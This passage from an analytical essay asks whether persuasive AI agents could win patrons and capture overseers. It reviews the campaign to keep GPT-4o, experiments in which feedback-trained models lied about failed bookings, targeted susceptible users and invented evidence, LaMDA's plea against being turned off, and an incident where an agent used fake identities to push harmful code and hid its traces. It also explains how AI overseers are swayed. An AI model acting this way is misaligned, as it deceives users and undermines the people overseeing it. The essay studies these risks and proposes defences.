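Wu found that posting peaked around the retirement, at a higher level than the previous August's peak. OpenAI still retired the model. On 28 February, about thirty people held a vigil with hundreds of paper cranes outside its San Francisco headquarters. 量子位 reports that by 11 October a petition to keep GPT-4o had 23,930 signatures and OpenAI still hadn't answered the campaigners.

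Some of them had instead begun asking OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone with suitable computers could run a copy. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group asked for the weights of the March 2025 version, or at least a promise not to delete them. If OpenAI published the weights, it could no longer retire or correct copies that other people were running. The idea had little support. A petition for it collected 472 signatures, and only 3.5% of the posts that made demands in Wu's study asked for preservation or independent use.

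OpenAI still sells other companies access to older versions of GPT-4o through its API. It removed the version that matched ChatGPT's from the API on 17 February 2026, and Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date when all API access to GPT-4o will end.

### Sincere personas and patterns that spread

Lopez's cases raise the question of whether the personas were manipulating people. *Persona Parasitology* separates this from whether the pattern of text behind a persona is dangerous.

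Suppose one seed produces a persona that enjoys private conversation, and another produces one that is afraid of being forgotten and asks its user to post the seed online. After a month there will probably be many more copies of the second, even if both personas are sincere. By the same logic, the essay argues, personas that seem to suffer, or really do, may spread better than contented ones. A user therefore can't judge whether a pattern is exploiting them by whether the persona is sincere. They would have to look at what has happened to their own life and to other people who used the same seed text.

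This creates a problem for one of Lopez's suggestions. Lopez thinks that personas with enough agency would not become parasites if they had better options, and that people could trade with them, for example by giving them computing time. That is an argument for letting AI own something. But trade could give a persona all the computing time it wanted without changing which seeds get copied, because people might still feel moved to share the seed it came from.

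The essay makes four predictions:

- Distinct strains will develop for different routes, such as long private relationships or posting on Reddit.
- Traits that help a pattern spread, such as forming pairs and arguing for AI rights, will last longer than decoration such as spirals.
- If companies suppress these personas, subtler ones will appear within months.
- Cases will divide into very mild and very harmful ones, with fewer in between.

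According to the essay, if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. Individual personas spreading by several routes at once would also count against the theory.

Lai and Wu's study of the #Keep4o campaign can't settle these questions, because they classified arguments about a model and did not track personas from user to user. A proper test would repeat Lopez's search with a defined sample and record how each persona spread and what happened to its user.

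The campaign changed in a way that resembles the third prediction. People asked first for GPT-4o's return, then for OpenAI to stop switching them to other models, then for the weights, and finally for a promise not to delete them. But campaigners who keep losing will naturally ask for less, which can explain the change without any selection among personas.

### Selection, training or loyalty?

GPT-4o was selected for recruiting only if OpenAI kept versions of it because users campaigned for them. OpenAI clearly did this once, in August 2025. Before then, it relied on ratings, tests and usage to decide which versions to keep, none of which measured whether anyone would join a protest.

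Training for approval better explains how the model came to have such devoted users. If training rewards a model for pleasing people in each conversation, some will grow attached to it over a year and object when a company takes it away. The model doesn't need to plan any of this. A reader of *Persona Parasitology* adds that a model could learn to reshape people's personalities over months only if training added up rewards across many conversations. But OpenAI describes rating individual responses.

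VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports a similar view from a critic named Terre, who called the campaign itself evidence of the problem. Terre argued that GPT-4o catered to people so well that it shaped them into resisting its retirement. Terre may be right about the effect, but the notorious April update explains little of it. That version was in full use for only about three days, so the attachments must have come mostly from GPT-4o's ordinary manner.

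Customer loyalty also explains a good deal of the protest. OpenAI had withdrawn, without warning, a product that people were paying for and that some needed for work. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, attributes the protest to grief over a lost attachment, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". This seems too sweeping, because 28% of the posts that gave reasons in Wu's study complained that nothing equivalent was available. But the second protest was larger than the first, even though OpenAI gave two weeks' notice that time, which suggests that the lack of warning was not the main grievance.

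Users' loyalty to a model can also influence which traits are selected for in its successors. OpenAI writes that feedback from GPT-4o's users "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personalities. Hendrycks argues that a trait can be passed on even if the original doesn't survive, and here the campaigners lost GPT-4o but helped pass on its warmth. At the same time, OpenAI was selecting against another of GPT-4o's traits, since it listed less unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Boudry would call this domestication, and it will work if a model can be warm without making users dependent on it. Experiments on training for approval can test that more directly than GPT-4o's history can.

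### Would an ownership ban have mattered?

GPT-4o owned nothing and its supporters were unpaid, so a ban on AI owning assets would not have changed its position or the campaign. The campaigners also did nothing a court could punish. Opponents of a ban can fairly say that an AI's supporters made a leading company reverse a decision in one day.

It's less clear how much of that reversal was due to devotion to GPT-4o. If all 6,270 accounts in Wu's study had paid $20 a month, they would have earned OpenAI about $125,000 a month. ChatGPT's mobile apps alone earned an estimated $20.3 million in May 2024. OpenAI was probably more worried that the protesters spoke for a larger group of customers, many of whom disliked GPT-5 or missed one of the other models it had removed. Users wrote even more posts in February 2026, when hardly anyone still used GPT-4o, but those posts achieved nothing.

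The retirement supports the case for relying on intermediaries. The campaign was public, and OpenAI could refuse its demands. The lawsuits may have given it another reason to refuse, as that side of the argument would predict. GPT-4o also had not won over everyone at the company. In November 2025 one member of its technical staff wrote of the model, "I hope it dies soon."

Money would not have saved GPT-4o either, at least not directly. A persona with its own wallet could have paid for API access only for as long as OpenAI sold it. The company that controls the weights can cut off access whether or not AIs can own property.

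The campaigners failed because they did not control that chokepoint and could only ask OpenAI to keep GPT-4o running. Someone who pays for an agent's server can keep the agent running without asking. If OpenAI had published the weights, the thirty people at the vigil could probably have pooled their money to rent a machine and run GPT-4o themselves.

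## Experiments that train models to win people over

In November 2024, five months before OpenAI began rewarding GPT-4o for users' thumbs-up, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tried the same kind of reward on a small model in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model with about 8 billion parameters, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models. Then they trained it towards replies that earned a thumbs-up and away from replies that earned a thumbs-down, and repeated the cycle until approval stopped rising.

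Harmful behaviour appeared within a few training cycles. When a flight-booking tool failed, the model told users that the booking had gone through, because users who heard about the error tended to give a thumbs-down. In conversations modelled on therapy, it encouraged people who wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone.

In those first runs every user rewarded such answers, which is unrealistic, so Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible. The model learned to pick these users out from their background descriptions. It encouraged only them and gave the other 98% ordinary advice, even when the descriptions never called anyone gullible. This matters for recruitment because an agent looking for a patron doesn't have to win over everybody. By the earlier estimate, an iLands agent could survive if one recipient in 870 were generous.

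Because the model targeted susceptible users, its manipulation was also hard to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between the original model and the one trained with a group of users of whom 2% were susceptible. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the manipulation. When another model vetoed the worst conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking.

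None of these experiments had human participants. OpenAI's April 2025 update did use real users' ratings, but the updated model flattered people in general, so the update doesn't confirm the finding about targeting.

### Competing for customers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, replaced the thumbs-up with competition. The title is their name for competitive success that comes at the cost of honesty and safety. They trained two models of about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, as follows:

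1. The model reads about a real product, political candidate or news event and writes two messages about it.
2. Twenty simulated people with different biographies, all played by GPT-4o-mini, comment on the messages and choose one.
3. The researchers train the model on the message that most of the audience preferred and throw the other away.

In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Both versions are small-scale forms of selection that act on messages instead of whole agents. Training consisted of only one pass over 1,024 products, candidates or events. GPT-4o then checked the trained models' messages about 1,024 new ones for deception and other harms. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

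These are the results for text feedback. A model that had learned nothing would win 50% of its contests against the untrained version.

| Task and model | Contests won | Type of harm | Share of messages before | Share after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
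| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou summarise the sales result as a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The trained Llama won 56.3% of its contests instead of 50%, but no actual purchases took place. Misleading pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60% of all pitches, or about three more in every thousand. The two headline figures also come from different training methods. The simpler method produced the 6.3% gain with 5.7% more deception, while text feedback produced a 5.9% gain with 14.0% more deception. The summary for elections, a 4.9% gain with 22.3% more disinformation, combines one model's gain with the other model's disinformation.

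Deception didn't reliably help models win, either. Under the simpler method, misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43% of Qwen's messages (from about 9 to 15 out of 1,024), but Qwen won only 50.1% of its contests.

The largest harm was on social media, where Qwen's disinformation nearly tripled. Some of it was slight, such as a post that gave 80 deaths for a bombing in Pakistan when the news article reported at least 78. Llama's disinformation fell by more than a quarter on the same task, although its posts became more popular. The two models started far apart and both ended near 5%, so perhaps this audience favoured a style that contains a certain amount of invention.

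The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated people. When they used traits such as age and income instead of biographies, misrepresentation and populist language still rose, by 18.0% and 19.3% on average. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 5.7%.

El and Zou also tested one of the trained models, a Llama, on real people. Choosing between pairs of product descriptions, people preferred the trained model's version 520 times out of 925 (56.2%), almost exactly the rate in simulation. Misleading pitches can't account for most of that lead. They made up about 2.6% of the model's output, so even if all of them had won, they would have added only about 1.3 points to the expected 50%. Most of what the model learned must have been legal ways to sell better.

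### Rewarding a change of mind

A stronger reward had a much larger effect on honesty. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in trials from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. A larger model played the juror. The prosecutor sent three messages, and its reward was the change in the juror's stated probability of convicting. It was allowed to use only a fixed list of evidence from the real trial, which made invented facts easy to count.

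Before training, the smaller model raised a sceptical juror's probability from 10% to 59% on average. After 100 training steps, it raised it to 96%. Over the same training, invented facts rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also began to pressure the juror directly, saying things like "I urge you to update your belief". Invented facts appeared in 73% of trials when the models trained against a neutral juror, and in nearly all trials when they trained against a sceptical one. If that pattern holds elsewhere, people whose job is to doubt an AI would encounter the most invented facts.

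The trained models also invented substantially more when trying to persuade a buyer to view a house or a patient to follow nutrition advice, two tasks they had never trained on.

Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 conversations and found that misrepresentation, pressure and false information were among the tactics most strongly associated with a change of mind. Logical argument was also associated with a change of mind. The reward did not distinguish between these tactics, so training could favour whichever effective one the model used first.

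Some of the fabrication wasn't lying in the ordinary sense, because the models often failed to recognize their own claims as false. When the researchers asked them whether claims they had made up were true, the models got worse at spotting the false ones as training went on, and did even worse when asked in the middle of a trial. A prosecutor model that can't tell its own inventions from the evidence may be harder to catch than one that lies knowingly, because its stated reasoning won't admit to making anything up.

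### How persuasive current models are

A model trained to persuade an AI juror may have learned only what works on AI jurors. The largest experiments on people come from a group around Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 models and measured how far their opinions moved on a scale of 0 to 100.

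Training for persuasion mattered more than model size. In the most effective method, the model drafted at least twelve replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training a model to imitate 9,000 successful conversations made no significant difference. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point, so the danger in Williams and colleagues' result probably comes more from choosing whom to target than from customising what to say.

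The methods that increased persuasion tended to reduce accuracy. Picking the most persuasive reply lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The 27 March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Lopez blames the March version for the surge in "awakened" personas. OpenAI hadn't described the update as training for persuasion, and the researchers had instructed the model to persuade. But the result fits Lopez's suspicion that the model's effect on people had changed.

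Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which covers four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Each person chatted by text with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. The first three experiments measured opinions on British policy. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. These debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research, and could win up to £1,000.

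| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional charity canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. No individual human did better than the AI average.

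The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Across all conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted very well how persuasive it was. Accurate and inaccurate claims worked about equally well, and people could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

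Among people who answered again in September 2026, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. An agent that persuades a stranger once will therefore usually have to persuade them again. However, these conversations lasted 14 minutes on average, so they provide little evidence about a companion that someone has talked to every day for a year.

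### Getting people to act

A recruit has to act, and changing a person's opinion may not be enough to make them do so. In the fourth experiment, the AI competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence, compared with a conversation about something else. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about whether to donate.

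At that rate, one conversation would pay for roughly a day of an iLands agent's computing. But a firm had paid the participants to listen, and they were giving money they had just received to a famous charity. An agent asking for money for itself would probably get less.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to persuade British adults to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. The petitions covered subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

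Across 15 combinations of model and prompt, there was almost no correlation between changing people's opinions and getting their signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change minds but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The best strategy for getting signatures, which let the model combine all the others, raised signing by 23.7 points. The models changed opinions mainly among people who disagreed, and got signatures mainly from people who already agreed.

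Recruiting may therefore depend more on finding sympathisers than on converting sceptics. The iLands emails to researchers who study AI suffering look like a crude attempt to find them. The GPT-4o campaigners also seem to fit this pattern, since they needed little convincing that the model was worth keeping. If so, a reward for changing opinions, like the one in the Old Bailey trials, may not be the best way to produce a good recruiter.

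Persuasion is even easier when someone is already about to act. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose a free e-book, and most weren't told that a random fifth of the catalogue was "sponsored". With an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, about what would be expected by chance. With a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61.2% did. Fewer than a quarter of the people who used this chatbot noticed any bias. Adding a visible "Sponsored" label and an explicit warning lowered the share who chose a sponsored book only slightly, to 55.5%.

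Instructing the chatbots to hide their intent made it even rarer for people to notice it, but also lowered the share they persuaded to 40.7%. The chatbots could change which book people picked much more easily than they could make people want one. When the researchers offered $1 in place of the book, around two-thirds of participants took the dollar, whichever way they had chosen.

### Skill and disposition

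The case against an ownership ban depends on these effects spreading from the people who provide an agent's resources to the people who are supposed to check it. The best-known evidence that narrow training can have broad effects is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes later work that produced the same effect with incorrect advice in several fields. Researchers also found a pattern of activity inside the model that they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the model misbehave, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour.

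If persuasion training activated something similar, a model that had learned to mislead customers might become untrustworthy in general. Nobody has shown this in the persuasion experiments described here. El and Zou use "emergent misalignment" in their subtitle, but they mean harm that arises as a by-product, and they tested each model on the job it had trained for. Wei and colleagues did find that the effects of training spread to new tasks, but all of those tasks involved persuading someone. Williams and colleagues found that harmful habits often carried over between their settings. Yet the same models scored about as well as before on general tests for flattery and toxicity, so either the spread was limited or the tests were poor.

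Two things could spread, skill and disposition. Skill is how often a model succeeds when it tries to persuade someone, and disposition is how often it tries when nobody has asked it to. A retired con artist, for example, has the skill without the disposition, and a model could have either one without the other.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports Google DeepMind experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the US and India, most of whom talked with Gemini 3 Pro about public policy, investments or health supplements. In some conversations, the model had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to guilt and fear. In others, it had the same goal but was told not to deceive. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies were manipulative in the first group and 8.8% in the second. Participants in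 the two groups changed their beliefs and behaviour at about the same rate, and replies that appealed to fear or guilt were associated with less success.

A stronger tendency to manipulate therefore doesn't make a model better at it. This is partly reassuring, since it suggests that selection for successful persuasion need not favour the most manipulative tactics. But it is also worrying that a model given a goal and no instructions to manipulate still did so in 8.8% of its replies.

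Success in one field was also a poor predictor of success in another. The model was very effective on investments, less so on policy, and least effective on health. Part of that gap may be because the comparison groups read information cards instead of talking to the model, and the health cards were unusually convincing. Still, the participants in all three fields were members of the public answering an online survey, so these settings differed less from each other than persuading a customer differs from persuading an auditor.

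A proper test of the claim about officials would have to train models on one group of people and try them on another:

1. Start with one model and make three copies. Train the first to get strangers to pay it, the second to earn as much by managing stock or trading, and the third to raise money honestly.
2. Put each copy in front of people with an auditor's training, who have documents, colleagues and a procedure to follow, and who earn more when they reach the right answer.
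3. To measure skill, order each copy to get a false account approved and count the successes.
4. To measure disposition, give each copy an ordinary job in which a false account would help it, without suggesting that it lie, and count the attempts.

The experiment needs the second copy because extra training of any kind might make a model more capable. If the trading copy lied to auditors as often as the persuading one, an ownership ban would have no special effect. This is plausible because models have already lied to suppliers in vending simulations that rewarded profit.

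How often a model misleads auditors depends on its disposition to try multiplied by its skill when it does. Suppose, using invented rates, that an untrained model tries to mislead auditors in 1% of cases and succeeds in 5% of those attempts, so that it misleads them in one case out of 2,000. In the Old Bailey experiment, training made the smaller model about 1.75 times as persuasive and about six times as prone to invent facts. If only the gain in skill carried over to auditors, the model would mislead them in about one case in 1,140. If only the change in disposition carried over, the rate would be about one in 330, and if both did, about one in 190. Neither change is likely to carry over in full, but disposition changed far more than skill, so it is probably more important to measure.

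The skill may not carry over well. Getting a patron to pay means prompting someone sympathetic to act, whereas getting an auditor to approve a false account usually means changing a sceptic's mind. In the petition experiments, different methods worked best for each. The AI's advantage over debaters also depended on producing many claims quickly, so an overseer who accepts only short written answers and takes a day to check them would remove much of that advantage.

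Disposition faces fewer such obstacles, because a habit of saying whatever wins agreement doesn't depend on who is listening. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the habit was strongest with the most sceptical listener. Researchers can learn whether AI systems have this habit by studying the systems' attempts to influence officials and overseers outside the laboratory, but they need training experiments to learn where it comes from.

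### Teaching a model to persuade honestly

Persuasion training doesn't have to make a model dishonest. Wei and colleagues tried several remedies on their prosecutor models. Giving the models a list of forbidden tactics reduced their use at first, but the effect wore off during training, and the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a tactic was forbidden and then used it. Teaching them to recognise fabrications made them nearly perfect at recognising them but barely improved their conduct.

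Changing the reward worked much better. The researchers first trained the models on clean examples written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, and then subtracted points for every forbidden tactic. This cut forbidden tactics per trial by 72.1% in the smaller model and 60.5% in the larger, while persuasiveness still rose by 31.0% and 48.5%. The models could learn to persuade honestly, but they gained less than they had without the penalty, when persuasiveness rose by about 76% and 132% from slightly different starting points. Most of the drop in forbidden tactics came from less bullying, while distortion of the facts was harder to remove.

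Honesty may be less of a disadvantage when persuading people. In the 2025 political conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues told one large model to use made-up information. Its claims became less accurate, but it was no more persuasive than when they asked it for facts. The Old Bailey results may differ because a prosecutor with a short list of evidence soon runs out and can add to the case only by inventing more, while a model arguing about housing policy can keep finding genuine statistics.

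An agent that depends on donations is closer to the prosecutor. It has a few true facts about itself, such as its balance and what it has made, and it has to move every stranger it writes to with those facts. If an ownership ban made more agents depend on donations, it would put them where the incentive to make things up is strongest.

Somebody also has to impose the penalty. Wei and colleagues could because they had the full list of evidence and used another model to check every trial. A large developer could build a similar system, but a person who runs a copied agent on a rented server and earns a share of what it collects has neither the means nor much reason to. Platforms are better placed to do it. iLands, for example, could check emails against each agent's balance and block any that describe running out of tokens as death.

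## When the person persuaded is an overseer or an official

An AI agent that persuades a stranger to pay its server bill can stay online for another month. To capture an institution, it has to persuade the people who decide what AI systems may do, and those people usually answer to others. At Google in 2021 and 2022, a chatbot convinced an engineer testing it that it was sentient.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

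Blake Lemoine worked in Google's Responsible AI organisation. In autumn 2021 he began testing LaMDA, an unreleased chatbot, for discriminatory language and hate speech. *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022) reports that LaMDA began talking about its rights when he asked it about religion. It changed his mind about one of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and told him that being turned off would be "exactly like death for me". It also said that it did not need money because it was an AI. Lemoine took this remark as a sign of self-awareness and later said it had led him "down the rabbit hole".

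Lemoine then began to act on LaMDA's behalf. In April 2022 he sent Google executives a document called "Is LaMDA Sentient?" He spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered Google's unethical conduct, and he published transcripts of his conversations with LaMDA. He also invited a lawyer to his home to talk to LaMDA. According to *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022), Lemoine insisted that LaMDA had asked for a lawyer and chosen to retain this one. The lawyer soon backed off because, by Lemoine's account, he was afraid of being disbarred.

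Two senior managers at Google looked into Lemoine's claims and rejected them. The company put him on paid leave in June for breaking its confidentiality rules, and CNN (2022) reported in July that Google had fired him. Just before he lost access to his account, he emailed 200 colleagues to say that LaMDA was sentient and ask them to take care of it, but nobody replied.

Convincing Lemoine changed little, partly because his job was to report on hate speech and he had no power to grant LaMDA anything. The people who did have that power could examine LaMDA for themselves. Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient* quotes Google as saying that LaMDA had been through 11 reviews. Google also said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that nobody else had claimed it seemed alive, according to Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who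 sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022). Blaise Agüera y Arcas had written that he "felt the ground shift" under his feet when he talked to LaMDA, but he was one of the two managers who rejected Lemoine's claims.

LaMDA's effect also depended on who was talking to it. When Tiku asked whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine said Tiku had never treated it like one, and coached her on how to phrase her messages. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team who used to call Lemoine "Google's conscience", read a shortened version of his document and saw only a computer program. Colleagues without Lemoine's expectations would probably have had much duller conversations with LaMDA than he did.

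Google's rejection of Lemoine's claim is only partly reassuring. Google had commercial reasons to reject it, so the decision doesn't prove that its checks were good. LaMDA was also far less capable than current models. And Lemoine released confidential material before anyone stopped him. A convinced tester with access to a model's weights might copy them, and firing the tester would not delete the copies.

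### Letters to legislators

Officials hear from many more strangers than a company's testers do. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* describes a 2020 experiment in which the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether state legislators would answer letters written by AI. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues. Kreps and Kriner trained GPT-3, OpenAI's best model at the time, on these letters and had it write new ones. They sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 legislators across the United States.

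The response rate was only 2 percentage points lower for the AI's emails. On gun control and health policy the rates were almost identical, and on education the AI's was slightly higher, though that could be chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, the AI's rate was about 4 points lower. Some of its emails contained obvious mistakes, such as "Rebecca Johnson" describing herself as "a single father". Current models rarely make mistakes like that.

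The experiment measured whether the letters could pass as mail from voters, which they mostly could, but not whether they persuaded anyone. A legislator can answer a letter without changing a vote, and some replies may have come from staff. Kreps and Kriner warn that large numbers of such letters could give officials a false idea of what the public wants. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million comments on its internet rules. Only 6% were unique, which made the manipulation easy to detect, but a language model can make every comment different.

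### The vote on gas heaters

In June 2025 the board that regulates air quality for 17 million people in Southern California voted 7–5 against rules that would have favoured electric heaters over gas ones. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, though most agenda items draw fewer than ten comments. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that a public affairs consultant, Matt Klink, had hired CiviClick, which advertises itself as an AI-powered advocacy platform, to produce the emails. When the agency's staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders, only five answered, and three of those knew nothing about the emails.

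Government Technology republished the *Los Angeles Times* report as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a headline that goes further than the evidence. Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board, but CiviClick's chief executive has since denied using AI in this campaign, and the board was under other pressure too. Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge in court any ban or penalty on gas appliances. In *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling*, published by the Orange County Board of Supervisors, two of the board's directors objected to the cost and said that more than 250 people had spoken out against the rules. The *Times* reported that about 250 people took part in the meeting and that some of them supported the rules.

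If the emails did change the result, they only had to convince the board members that voters thought gas heaters were better, even if the members themselves disagreed. An AI trying to loosen the rules on AI could use the same method, which would be easier than winning an argument with an expert regulator.

Officials can adapt, though. Two county commissioners in North Carolina discovered a similar CiviClick campaign when they replied to constituents who had no idea what the commissioners were talking about. In Ireland, the office that hears appeals over environmental information stopped accepting them by email after receiving long AI-written submissions full of errors, according to TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026). People must now appeal by web form or post. The office had seen no evidence of automated appeals, and one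 official pointed out that people could paste AI text into the form.

The Irish office also charges €50 for each appeal, so filing 20,000 would cost €1 million. If AI agents were banned from owning assets, such a fee would be a serious obstacle for an agent with no wealthy backer. The fee would do little to stop a rich company, and it may deter ordinary people with a genuine complaint.

None of these measures helps when officials themselves ask a chatbot for advice. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* examines this possibility, mainly in Germany and Switzerland. A chatbot that can steer readers towards a sponsored book without most of them noticing might also be able to slant a briefing note.

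### False identities in a security test

In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents had tried to deceive real people during one of its tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge using seven models. In ten of those runs, AISI counted 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the agents' task, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

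In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, who check proposed changes before accepting them, and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

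Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI had deliberately given it internet access and switched off some of its safety filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the challenge had no legitimate solution. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI can't yet say how far the agent thought the situation was fictional, but it does say that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

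Of these cases, this is the closest to an attempt at capture, because the target's job was to reject bad changes. The agent also attacked one of an overseer's main protections, the opinions of other people. A maintainer who sees three strangers supporting a change may think three people have looked at it.

### How oversight differs from a market

An agent looking for money needs only a few strangers to say yes, but one seeking an auditor's approval has to convince that particular auditor, who expects some of the people under review to lie.

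Expertise seems to make people harder to persuade. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research in which experts tended to discount AI advice even when it was better than their own judgement, while novices followed poor advice too readily. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people who knew more about investing moved less towards an AI's recommendations, although they rated the AI higher on moral trust. That finding comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs replicating.

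However, resisting AI advice can be a mistake. Experienced radiologists were especially likely to ignore correct AI advice when it contradicted their first diagnosis. An AI that wanted an expert's approval might therefore do best by agreeing with the expert's first impression. These studies concern advice, and don't show how an auditor would respond to an AI with something to gain. The study by Hackenburg and colleagues doesn't show this either, because its expert debaters were competing with the AI to persuade other people.

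Deciding in groups can help much more than individual scepticism, but only to the extent that members think for themselves. Suppose 300 people test a system and each has a 1 in 300 chance of coming to believe in it as Lemoine did. The chance that at least one will is about 63%, so a large company should expect it to happen. If the system instead needs three votes from a panel of five, and each member independently has the same 1 in 300 chance of being convinced, it succeeds about once in 2.7 million attempts. But if two members always vote with a respected colleague, convincing that colleague is enough, and the chance rises to about 1 in 300.

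The protection also weakens if an agent can resubmit a rejected request as often as it likes, or send it to a different reviewer each time, because the agent then needs only one approval, much as it would in a market.

Other AI systems now do much of the checking. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, measured how often AI overseers approved requests that they had grounds to reject. Approvals rose by an average of 31 percentage points when the requesting agent was told to deceive the overseer, 19 when it was told to persuade, and 6 when it was told to coerce. Some of the increase came from letting these agents keep arguing after a rejection, which the comparison group could not do. The agents told to persuade were also told not to make things up, but 57% of their conversations contained a false claim.

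The overseers were better at resisting threats than lies. When they rejected a request after a threat, they usually named the threat and set it aside. But in code reviews, they often repeated as fact the other agent's claims about the surrounding system, which that agent couldn't have verified. Giving an overseer its own access to the facts should therefore help more than warning it about pressure. A panel of five different models would probably help more than a panel of five copies of the same model, since whatever fools one copy is likely to fool the others.

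### From customers to institutions

The argument against a ban needs every link in this chain to hold:

| Link | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| An AI gets ordinary people to pay or act | Strong: experiments with thousands of people, and a few gifts to iLands agents |
| Rewarding success makes an AI more persuasive and less truthful | Moderate: training experiments, mostly with small models and simulated listeners |
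| A habit learned on customers carries over to people in authority | Inferred |
| An overseer gives way | Some: Lemoine, and AI overseers in simulations, though the software maintainer refused |
| The institution changes its decision | Weak: OpenAI restored GPT-4o, but under pressure from customers and only for six months |
| The institution goes on serving the AI's interests | Inferred |

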